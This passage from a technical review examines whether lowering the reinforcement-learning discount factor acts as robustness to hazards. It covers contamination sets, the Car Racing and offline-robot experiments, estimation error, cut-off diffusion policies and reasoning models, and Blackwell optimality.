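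A larger set, the total-variation ball, makes the agent account for some of the differences between actions. It contains every environment the adversary can make by moving up to R of the probability from some next states to others. The contamination set lies inside the ball of the same R, so the ball gives the adversary more options and its worst case is at least as bad. Wang and Zou mistakenly infer that the ball is "less conservative".

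An adversary limited to contamination reduces the probability of every original outcome by the same proportion. With the total-variation ball, it can take all the probability it moves from the best outcome. Suppose R is 0.1, the worst state is worth 0, and the agent can choose between a certain 10 and an even chance of 20 or 0.4.

| Uncertainty set | Certain 10 | Even chance of 20 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
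| No adversary | 10 | 10.2 |
| Contamination, R = 0.1 | 9 | 9.18 |
| Total-variation ball, R = 0.1 | 9 | 8.2 |

Under contamination, the gamble still has a slightly higher value than the alternative, as it did without an adversary. Under a total-variation ball, the alternative has the higher value, because the adversary can lower the value of an action more when that action relies on a lucky outcome.

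When every action has a single certain outcome, the two sets are identical, because the adversary can only take probability from that outcome. Neither set would have helped in the earlier two-corridor example, where the shorter corridor turned out to be dangerous after training. Under both, the corridors are equally risky at each step, so the agent would still take the shorter one.

Researchers disagree about how useful contamination is. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems that suffer random disturbances, attacks or bad samples, partly because it is mathematically simple. Wang and colleagues call the contamination set "very limited" and give its equivalence to a lower discount factor as an example. They are right about agents that need to respond to particular dangers. But if the concern is a rare disaster that is equally likely everywhere,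 the equivalence is convenient, because an ordinary algorithm with only its discount factor changed gives the best robust policy.

### The driving experiment

Car Racing is a simulated driving task from Gymnasium, a collection of reinforcement-learning environments. The agent sees the track as a 96 by 96 pixel colour image and picks one of 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The track has 281 tiles, worth about 3.6 points each, and the agent loses 0.1 points per step. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and going too far off the track is the fail state.

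Zhang and colleagues added two constraints:

- **Slow driving:** the car scores 1 for each step on which it brakes, and the discounted total must be at least 2.
- **Edge driving:** the car scores between 0 and 10 at each step, depending on its distance from the centre of the lane, and the discounted total must be at least 4.

Both constraints can conflict with covering the track quickly, but neither measures safety. The edge-driving constraint rewards the car for moving closer to the side of the track, which brings it closer to the fail state.

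Zhang and colleagues trained agents with three discount factors, keeping the other settings and the random seeds the same. Each agent learned from a fixed set of recorded driving data. In each of 25 rounds, it learned a policy for the current balance between reward and constraints, and the algorithm then adjusted that balance. Each trained agent picked one of its 25 policies at random at the start of each episode.

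| Training discount | Matching R | Effective horizon | Average steps until the adversary intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 steps | never intervenes |
| 0.925 | 2.6% | 13.3 steps | 38 |
| 0.90 | 5.3% | 10 steps | 19 |

Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents with altered engine power, inertia, braking strength and steering angle. They scored every agent with an evaluation discount factor of 0.95, since the lower discount factors were only a means of making the policies robust. They judged the agents first on whether they met the constraints and only then on reward.

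Agents trained with lower discount factors met the constraints better when power, inertia or braking strength changed. When the steering angle changed, they met more constraints and in some cases also earned more reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor produced a more robust policy in this task.

The evidence comes from one task, two levels of robustness and three random seeds. The results appear only as charts, averaged over the seeds and over changes of similar size. The experiment tested only two lower discount factors, too few to show how far lowering γ keeps helping.

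The scores also depend mostly on the start of the race. At an evaluation discount of 0.95, the first 59 steps carry 95% of the weight. An episode can last 1,000 steps, but a car that earned points steadily and then left the track at step 100 would lose less than 1% of its possible score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the agents could finish a lap with altered steering.

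### Whether the theorem explains the result

The altered cars were not in the contamination set. At R = 5.3%, every environment in the set must produce the original next state at least 94.7% of the time, which allows for a disaster every 19 steps on average. A car with a weaker engine ends up in a slightly different place whenever it accelerates, and a car that turns more sharply does so whenever it steers, so both almost never produce the original next state. These changes are also outside the total-variation ball, because the ball depends on how often the next state differs, however small the difference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them.

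The task also departs slightly from the theorem's assumptions. The car loses 0.1 points per step, so at γ = 0.95 being stuck on the track can have a value as low as −2, which is worse than the fail state's zero. This difference is smaller than the reward for one tile, so it is unlikely to matter much.

A lower training discount factor also makes the constraints harder to meet, and this alone could explain much of the result. Suppose a car brakes on a steady fraction of its steps. To score 2, it needs to brake on 10% of them at γ = 0.95, but on 20% at γ = 0.90. When the second car is scored at 0.95, it gets 4, twice what the test requires, so it could lose half its braking and still pass. In the theory, this margin is part of the protection against the worst case. But a designer could get about the same margin by training at 0.95 with thresholds of 4 and 8, without making the agent value future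 reward less.

Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds close to the scores of the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.95, so that it met the slow-driving constraint but failed the edge-driving one. An agent that drove further from the centre could therefore do better on the constraints than the 0.95 agent, even with the car unchanged.

There is also some doubt about how the training enforced the constraints. Zhang and colleagues define them as minimums, but the training objective printed in their paper penalises an agent for exceeding a threshold, which would make them maximums. If the code did the same, a lower discount factor would have let the car brake about twice as much, which could also have helped it pass a test that required braking.

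Another possible explanation is that policies with shorter horizons are easier to learn. The agent had a fixed amount of data, and errors in its value estimates build up over the horizon. The main factor in Zhang and colleagues' own bound on the reward lost to these errors is about eight times smaller at γ = 0.90 than at 0.95. Such a bound may greatly overstate the actual loss, but it shows that an agent might do better at 0.90 just because it has learned its task more accurately. Hu and colleagues treat this protection from estimation error as a separate effect of lowering the discount factor.

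The first control would be to compare each agent's score in the altered car with its own score in the unaltered one. If the agent trained at 0.90 leads by the same amount in both cars, it is a better driver or has a larger margin, but it isn't more robust. If it is more robust, its lead should grow as the changes get larger.

Repeating the training with much more data would test the learning explanation, because estimation errors should shrink while the benefit predicted by the theorem should remain. Training agents at 0.95 with higher thresholds would show how much of the result comes from the stricter constraints.

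A direct test of the theorem would leave the car unchanged and send it to the fail state with a fixed probability at each step. With accurate learning and no constraints, the agent trained at 0.90 should earn the most when that probability is 5.3%, and the agent trained at 0.95 when it is zero. If the agent trained at 0.90 did best in both cases, the theorem could not explain its advantage.

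## Simulated robots trained on fixed data: robustness or estimation error

In the Car Racing experiment, agents trained with lower discount factors coped better with an altered car, but perhaps only because policies with short horizons are easier to learn from limited data. This explanation is older than the experiment and has a good deal of evidence behind it. An agent usually has only estimates of its environment, and a lower discount factor limits the harm from errors in those estimates, even if the environment never changes and nothing ever stops the agent.

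Suppose an agent can take a bonus of 5 and then work in room A, or skip the bonus and work in room B. Both rooms give a reward of 1 per step forever, but the agent's few observations of room B happened to average 1.1. At γ = 0.99, the steps after the first have a combined weight of 99, so the error makes room B look 9.9 better and the agent wrongly skips the bonus. At γ = 0.95, the combined weight is 19, so the error adds only 1.9 and the agent takes the bonus.

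The lower discount factor can also reduce the agent's score. If the reward in room B really were 1.1, an operator who scored the agent at 0.99 would want it to skip the bonus, but the agent trained at 0.95 would take it and score 4.9 lower.

### Fewer policies to choose from

In 2008, Petrik and Scherrer studied planning with approximate values and showed that a lower discount factor might be advisable when the approximation error is large, according to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020).

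*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the effect as a form of overfitting, in which a learner fits accidents of its data. The agent estimates transition probabilities from a sample and then plans as though the estimates were exact. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, the only policy that can be best at γ = 0 is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates once γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, a quirk of the data is more likely to make a bad policy look best.

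Raising γ never shrinks the set of candidate policies, because any policy that is best at γ = 0.9 in some environment is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of it, where each action has a 91% chance of leaving the agent where it is.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the total loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the cost of planning at γ when the operator scores the result at a higher evaluation discount γₑ. If rewards lie between 0 and some largest reward, this cost is at most

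(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γₑ)) × the largest reward

For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, this limit is 0.04 / (0.05 × 0.01), or 80 times the largest reward. That is the difference between the two values of earning the largest reward at every step, which are 100 times that reward at 0.99 and 20 times at 0.95. No policy can be worth more than 100 times the largest reward, so the limit rules out very little. Hu and colleagues, who use the same formula, say it is usually very loose.

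The second term covers errors in the estimated model. It is proportional to 1/(1−γ)², which is 25 times smaller at γ = 0.95 than at 0.99, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Raising γ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the best γ is a compromise that rises as the data grow. The theorem is no use for choosing a specific value of γ, however. With ten states and two actions, the two terms at γ = 0.95 add up to less than 100 only after about 11,000 observations of every action in every state (at 95% confidence, counting all 1,024 policies).

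The effect appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated random environments of ten states and gave the agent 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state. As γ rose, the chosen policy kept scoring better in the agent's own model, but in the true environment it improved and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the agent had more observations.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the older limits for ignoring the structure of the environment. They derive one that depends on how much the agent's actions affect the next state. If actions have no effect on it, planning at γ = 0 loses no reward, however much the operator values future rewards. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the full state.

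### A penalty on large values

The argument from overfitting applies to agents that build a model of the environment. Amit and colleagues found a related effect in temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. At a discount factor γ, the size of the correction depends on

r + γV(next) − V(present)

Taking out a factor of γ/γₑ turns this into

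(γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(next) − V(present) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(present)]

The first three terms in the brackets are an ordinary correction at the higher discount γₑ, with rewards scaled up slightly. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero in proportion to its size, as would adding a penalty of (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) times the square of each value. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, this multiplier is 0.021 and the rewards are about 4% larger. With the learning rate reduced to match, the two methods produce identical estimates at every step of training.

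Amit and colleagues compared lowering the discount factor with keeping γ at 0.99 and adding a standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters. Such penalties are common in machine learning because a very large estimate based on little data is often partly error. In small grid environments, the two methods brought similar improvements. This counts against a hazard explanation, since the penalty doesn't change the belief about survival implied by γ.

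They also trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for at most 200,000 time steps and scored them by their total undiscounted reward in 1,000 new episodes. Discount factors around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower ones generally did best with less data. The penalty on parameters did better than a lower discount factor on some robots and worse on others.

### Adding noise to the robots' data

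Hu and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They used TD3+BC, which learns values but also imitates the recorded actions. The recordings came from three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, which runs on a front and a back leg. Each dataset held 50 recordings of moderately good behaviour and up to 100 added fragments of random behaviour. The table gives the scores, which run roughly from 0 to 100.

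| Noisy trajectories added | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 | Walker2d, γ = 0.99 | Walker2d, γ = 0.95 | HalfCheetah, γ = 0.99 | HalfCheetah, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

With 100 noisy trajectories, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the Hopper score from 1.5 to 46.3. With clean data, the same change lowered the Walker2d score from 62.0 to 52.2. The lower discount factor seems to prevent a collapse when the data are bad but reduce performance somewhat when they are good.

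The discount factor made little difference for HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end when it falls, as those of Hopper and Walker2d do. It seems more likely that errors do more harm when a single bad step can end the episode than that the hazard explanation is right. Hopper and Walker2d can fall whichever data they learned from, but the lower discount factor helped them only when the data was noisy enough.

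The COMBO algorithm learns a model of the robot and trains partly on trajectories that the model generates. A lower discount factor improved its performance even without added noise, raising its score on clean Walker2d data from 26.1 to 65.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that the generated trajectories are noisy, which would explain why the lower discount factor helped on clean data.

The largest differences came from Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The method tested trains an ensemble of 50 value networks and relies on the lowest estimate. On a pen-manipulation task, it scored 3.6 at γ = 0.99 and 97.1 at γ = 0.95. On a door-opening task, the score rose from 2.2 to 106.4 when γ fell to 0.9, but on an object-relocation task, both versions scored below 1. A score of 3.6 means that learning had failed almost completely, so the comparison is better evidence of what this algorithm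 can learn than of how far ahead a robot hand should plan. All the results are averages over only three runs.

Hu and colleagues attribute the ensemble method's gains to pessimism, citing the equivalence between a lower discount factor and planning for the worst environment in a contamination set. However, their argument concerns uncertainty about which environment produced the data. Pessimism protects the agent against having learned the wrong model, but the agent is still deployed on the same robot that the data came from.

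### What the amount of data can reveal

If a lower discount factor helps because of errors in what the agent has learned, the best discount factor should rise as the data grow, but if it helps because of a real hazard, more data should not change the best value. For example, a robot that has a 5% chance of stopping at each step and is scored with a discount factor of 0.99 should be trained with one of about 0.94, even if its designer has unlimited data.

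The best discount factor rises with the amount of data in Jiang and colleagues' result, and a test by Hu and colleagues points the same way. They trained TD3+BC on 100 noisy trajectories and up to 1,000 better ones, using discount factors from 0.89 to 0.99. The best value increased with the number of better trajectories. This test isolates the effect of data quantity less well than Jiang and colleagues' does, because adding better trajectories also reduced the share of noisy ones.

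Pessimism about the learned model leads to the same prediction. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, the probability the agent assigns to the adversary is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If the right probability is 4% for one dataset, it is about 2% for a dataset four times as large, and the matching training discount rises from 0.95 to 0.97.

A second pattern in their results fits the estimation-error explanation. When the researchers made TD3+BC imitate the recordings more closely, the best discount factor was higher. Imitation keeps the agent near actions whose results are in the recordings, so discounting has fewer estimation errors to limit, but it would not protect the robot against a motor that fails at random.

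Both effects can operate at once. With a 5% hazard and little data, the best discount factor would start below 0.94 and rise as the data grew, but level off at 0.94 instead of continuing to 0.99. To detect a hazard this way, an experimenter would therefore need to find the value at which the best discount factor levels off.

These experiments changed the training data but not the test environment. They show that a lower discount factor can produce a much better policy, but the robot that scored 46.3 faced no risk that was missing from its recordings. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a lower discount factor protects against unseen hazards.

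These results also give a reason not to read a tuned discount factor as a belief about hazard. A discount factor of 0.95 worked well with noisy data because it suited that data and the algorithm. With cleaner or more plentiful data, the same robot would need a different one.

### A prior that trusts all data equally

Another way to limit estimation error is to start with a prior over transition probabilities. A common choice, the Dirichlet prior, amounts to adding imaginary observations to the real ones. If an agent has tried an action 10 times and its prior adds 10 imaginary results, the prior and the data get equal weight. After 1,000 real tries, the prior has about 1% of the weight.

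Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, prove that a lower discount factor leads to the same policy as an unusual prior. If the true discount factor is γ and the agent plans with a lower one, γₚ, it chooses as though, with probability (γ − γₚ)/γ, its next state came from a distribution that is the same for every state and action. The proof works like the one for the contamination set, and any such distribution will do, including a uniform one over all states. The agent plans as though its actions had less influence on where it goes.

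The odd part is the number of imaginary observations. To keep the prior's weight the same everywhere, it has to be

(γ − γₚ)/γₚ × the number of real observations

a formula that Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez had already derived for an even prior in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds 1 imaginary observation to an action the agent has tried 10 times, and 100 to an action it has tried 1,000 times. The prior is strongest where the agent needs it least.

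Rathnam and colleagues calculate how much weight an even prior should have to make estimates of the transition probabilities as accurate as possible. For an action in a ten-state environment that leads to either of two states with equal probability, their formula gives the prior 20% of the weight after 5 observations and 1.2% after 100. The matching planning discount factors are 0.79 and 0.98, so no single discount factor suits an agent that has tried one action 5 times and another 100 times.

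They tested the consequences in several small environments, and again in a longer paper, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024). One environment, River Swim, is a row of six states in which the agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against a current to a larger one. The researchers picked starting states and actions at random, so the data were only mildly uneven. Still, an even prior, which adds the same number of imaginary observations everywhere, generally led to better policies than a lower discount factor in River Swim and in random ten-state environments. The two methods did about equally well in a grid world.

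A prior in which the left action moves left and the right action moves right did even better in River Swim. Lowering the discount factor can't encode this knowledge, because it amounts to assuming that every action leads to the same mixture of states.

This uniform treatment is right if the designer lowered the discount factor to account for a fixed hazard, since a random power failure is no more likely after a rare action than after a common one. For limiting estimation error it is a mistake, and methods that adjust to the amount of data can do better. Because the reduction is the same for every action, a lower discount factor also gives an agent no additional reason to be careful with actions it has hardly tried, which are the most likely to have unexpected results.

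### When a high discount factor breaks the algorithm

Lower discount factors can also perform better because the learning algorithm works badly at high ones. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) trained an early deep Q-learning agent on Atari games while gradually raising γ. Once γ passed about 0.99, the agent's scores fell sharply and it greatly overestimated its future rewards.

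Gradually raising the discount factor helped when the increase stopped at 0.99. After 20 million steps, an agent trained this way averaged about 13,000 points in Q*bert, compared with 8,000 for an agent that used 0.99 throughout. The gradual increase sped up learning in four of the five games. Both agents finished with the same discount factor, so a difference in their final beliefs about survival can't explain the gap.

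More recent algorithms also have trouble with high discount factors. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested four widely used algorithms on 15 simulated-robot tasks that never end. They scored each agent by its average reward per step near the end of training, which a longer horizon ought to improve. Yet raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the score in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. On a humanoid robot that the environment put back on its feet after each fall, the increase in γ removed between 42% and 75% of the agents' advantage over random behaviour.

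Five of the tasks had no resets, so nothing interrupted the agent. On one of these, a four-legged robot, the agents still lost between 21% and 60% of their advantage at the higher discount factor. The lower setting can't have helped there by preparing them for interruptions. There were exceptions, most clearly a swimming robot on which three of the four algorithms did better at 0.999.

Part of the trouble is the size of the values. If an agent earns 5 per step on average, its values centre on 5/(1−γ), which is 500 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999. A 1% error in the network's estimate is then 5 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the difference between a good action and a bad one may be smaller than either. When Wan and colleagues tested this by adding 100 to every reward, which changes neither the horizon nor the ranking of policies, most of the agents did much worse.

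Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed most of this common amount and improved many of the scores. Performance still declined at high discount factors, but much less steeply. Some of the apparent benefit of short horizons therefore comes from a problem that a better algorithm can reduce.

A low discount factor isn't always the safer choice either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of a search program while it ran. Some runs were much longer than others, and conventional discounting consistently made the agents worse. Without discounting, a version of deep Q-learning learned well, while PPO struggled because its estimates varied too much from run to run. Both algorithms faced the same task with the same chance of being stopped, so the difference came from how they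 learn.

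## Computation that may be cut off: testing under a different stopping rule

A program that takes time to compute an action or an answer faces a literal hazard, because something may stop it before it finishes. A robot's controller may run out of time, or a user may refuse to wait. Such a cut-off ends one computation rather than the whole run, and the unfinished result may still have some value. Under the survival reading of γ, by contrast, a stopped agent receives no further reward.

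Researchers have trained simulated robots and language models to cope with such cut-offs and tested them under stopping rules different from the one used in training. Others have discounted a language model's reward for each token of reasoning but report no tests under a new limit.

### Refining a robot's action

A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them into an action over a series of steps, running a neural network at each one. Standard training scores only the finished action, so an action from halfway through may be useless. Salla, Saravanan and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, train the unfinished actions as well.

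Let aₜ be the action with t of 20 steps still to go, so that a₀ is finished. Its value Vₜ is the return the robot can expect if refinement continues to the end. A network learns this value from

Vₜ = h × Q(a₀) + (1−h) × Vₜ₋₁

where Q(a₀) is the value of executing the finished action and h is a hazard of 0.05 per step. Expanding the formula gives each stopping point a weight. The first gets 5%, the next 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, and the last 1.9%. The other 36% belongs to computations that finish.

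The true Vₜ equals Q(a₀) whatever the hazard h is, because refinement involves no further randomness and an unfinished action always leads to the same finished one. The choice of h affects only how the network learns that value. When Salla and colleagues varied h between 0.05 and 0.5, the share of its return the robot kept after a cut-off changed by less than 3 percentage points.

Two other parts of training cover the stopping points more directly, each by picking a step uniformly at random. One adjusts the policy so that the unfinished action at that step has a high predicted value. The other trains a small network, the completion map, to predict the finished action from the unfinished one. If refinement stops early, the robot executes this predicted action.

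### Why every stopping point needs some weight

Salla and colleagues state a proposition about transfer that assumes the training and test hazards are both above zero at every step. It says that, under the test hazard, the average predicted value is at most ε below the average value of the finished actions. The error ε depends on the ratio of the test hazard to the training hazard and on how well the network has learned. They give no formula for ε and support the proposition with an intuitive argument instead of a proof. The proposition also concerns predictions about finished actions, while a robot that is cut off has to execute an unfinished one.

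A simple calculation shows why the ratio matters for unfinished actions too. Let p(t) and q(t) be the probabilities of stopping at step t in training and in testing, and let loss(t) be what a single decision loses by stopping there. If q(t) is never more than C times p(t), then

average test loss = Σ q(t) loss(t) ≤ C × Σ p(t) loss(t) = C × average training loss

With 20 equally likely stopping points in training, C is at most 20. An average training loss of 1% could therefore rise to at most 20% in testing, if every run stopped at the worst point. If training gave some point no weight, the loss there would not affect the training score, and no finite C would limit the test loss if runs stopped there.

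The table shows the return of a simulated HalfCheetah robot under four test rules, as a percentage of its return with full refinement. SDAC and Diffusion-QL are earlier methods that train only the finished action.

| Method | Uniform stops | Geometric stops | Mostly late stops | Mostly early stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salla and colleagues | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| SDAC | 86.1% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 80.1% |
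| Diffusion-QL | 84.2% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 78.3% |

Salla and colleagues describe all four rules as unseen in training. That description is doubtful for the uniform and geometric rules, because the completion map was trained on uniform stops and a constant hazard produces geometric ones. The early and late rules are better tests, but they only change the probabilities of stopping points that had already occurred in training. The results come from one simulated robot and four training runs.

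Training the completion map on every stopping point was not enough by itself. In a separate experiment, Salla and colleagues cut refinement off after 2 of the 20 steps. The full system kept 99.0% of its return, while a version with a completion map trained this way but no value training kept 77.7%.

The four rules also vary only the step at which refinement stops, not the situation in which it stops. When the system set its own stopping point, it used 3 to 5 steps per action while running steadily and 15 to 20 after a push. A processor that ran short of time mainly after pushes would be a harder test.

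Transfer is probably easier here than in Pathworld. Preparing for a short life in Pathworld means giving up the long paths, but a diffusion policy can have a good action ready at every step without making the final action worse. With full refinement, the new method also scored higher than the older ones, reaching 348 on HalfCheetah compared with 331 for SDAC and 316 for Diffusion-QL.

### Discounting a language model's reasoning

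Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, producing it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, reward a correct answer with γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.999, the reward is 0.84 after 170 reasoning tokens and 0.80 after 218. The model would have the same chances of finishing its reasoning if each token carried a 0.1% risk of a cut-off that left no answer. The discount was meant to save computation, not to prepare models for interruptions.

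Ayoub and colleagues trained two smaller models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). They trained two larger models on another collection and tested them on four further sets. Of the discount factors they tried, they kept the one that gave the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy.

| Model | Test problems | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted | Mean tokens, discounted |
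|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
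| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose. Some of the larger accuracy gains come from small test sets. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there is fewer than two more correct answers per run through the set.

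Training limited responses to 786 tokens for GSM8K, 2,048 for MATH and 4,096 for the larger models. Ayoub and colleagues report no tests under other token limits. They changed the problems but not the stopping rule, so their results are not evidence that discounting prepares a model for a new cut-off. Shorter responses would more often finish before a random interruption. But a model's performance under a limit of, say, 100 tokens depends on whether it can answer from unfinished reasoning, which the discounted reward does not train it to do.

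### Reasoning models that researchers did cut off

Models without such practice can behave oddly when interrupted. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped several existing models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. Accuracy generally rose the later the cut-off came. After early cut-offs on hard problems, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times as long as usual. Even when one model was prompted to reason more briefly, cutting it off 30% of the way through programming problems made its answers 6.3 times their normal length. Models that learn brevity through discounting may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a concise model handles interruptions well.

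Training under a limit helps more, and the benefit can transfer to limits not used in training. In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a single limit of about 1,000 reasoning tokens, after which it had to answer. They then tested it on AIME 2024 problems under four limits.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Original model | After training with a limit of 1,000 |
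|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| 2,000 | 12.5% | 24.8% |
| 3,000 | 20.0% | 27.9% |

The model improved at three limits that training had never imposed. Training can therefore sometimes transfer to stopping points it gave no weight, although a guarantee like the one above requires weight on every stopping point. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learned to write a good answer from incomplete reasoning, which helps wherever the cut-off falls. At the 500-token limit, using the trained model only to write the answers raised accuracy from 2.1% to 10.8%, while using it only for the reasoning raised it to 3.5%. However, training lowered accuracy from 41% to 35% when the test had no limit.

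Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to using a hazard prior in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a model with cut-offs at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, weighted by a chosen probability distribution, and tested it at 32 limits from 0 to 8,000. It beat a conventionally trained model at every limit, and weighting the cut-offs equally worked best at small limits. However, a version that put all the weight for reasoning on 8,000 tokens also beat the conventional model at every limit. That version was still trained to write answers at all four cut-offs, and its training algorithm differed from the conventional one in other ways, so the distribution explains only part of the gain.

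### Blackwell optimality

Ayoub and colleagues base their method on an idea that David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor above some value less than 1. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, a policy's discounted value for γ near 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average number of steps in a correct response. As γ approaches 1, differences in p outweigh everything else, and L only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average.

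The theorem applies only if γ is close enough to 1. Suppose a model can reason for 100 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 95% of the time. The longer response has the higher discounted value when 0.95γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 0.9γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ above 0.99946. At γ = 0.999, the shorter, less accurate response has the higher value. In a further experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Ayoub and colleagues found that lowering γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

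### A range of hazards with one best policy

In a finite problem, an agent does not need a new policy every time the hazard changes slightly, even though each fixed hazard has its own discount factor γ. Smallwood showed that the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy's value in each state solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore either identical for every γ or equal at only finitely many points. There are also finitely many policies to compare, because the states and actions are finite and, for any given γ, some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal. The best policy can therefore change only finitely often as γ varies.

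The choice between a reward of 1 after 1 step and 2 after 10 steps has two segments, which meet at the switch found earlier, γ ≈ 0.926. Training at 0.93, 0.99 or 0.9999 produces the same policy, which waits for the larger reward and is optimal for every fixed hazard below 7.4% per step. If the operator also discounts rewards at 0.99 for reasons other than hazard, the chance of surviving each step times 0.99 must stay above 0.926, so the policy is optimal for hazards up to about 6.5%.

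The agent does not need to know the hazard rate if every possible rate falls in the same segment. A policy that is best at each of those rates is also best on average over them, so neither the shape of the hazard prior nor anything the agent could learn from surviving changes the decision. An exponential prior with mean 0.01 nearly meets this condition here, since it puts only about 0.05% of its probability on rates above the switch.

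Finding the segments is harder in larger problems. A policy can be best at low and high discount factors but not in between, as in the earlier two-branch example. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate in this way any number of times, so good results at two hazard rates do not guarantee good results between them. The last switch can also occur at a discount factor extremely close to 1. According to *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), the effective horizon at that switch can be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps in a problem with n states, or about a million steps for 60 states.

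General formulas for a safe γ usually give values too close to 1 to be practical. For a problem with two states, no randomness and whole-number rewards no larger than 2, Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula gives a γ within about 5 billionths of 1. Ayoub and colleagues derive a similar bound for language models, where every possible sequence of tokens is a state, but they chose γ by trial.

The result also requires a finite problem and an operator who cares only about expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, show that when the objective accounts for risk, the best discounted policy may change from step to step, so there are no longer finitely many policies to compare. Continuous choices cause a similar difficulty. If Pathworld offered a path of every length, with a reward equal to the square root of that length, the best reward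 to aim for at a known hazard rate λ would be 1/√(2λ). This changes whenever λ does, so no policy would be exactly optimal over a range of hazards. Small errors would make little difference, though, since assuming a rate 25% too high would lose about 1% of the expected reward.

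## Machine maintenance: hazards the agent's own actions change

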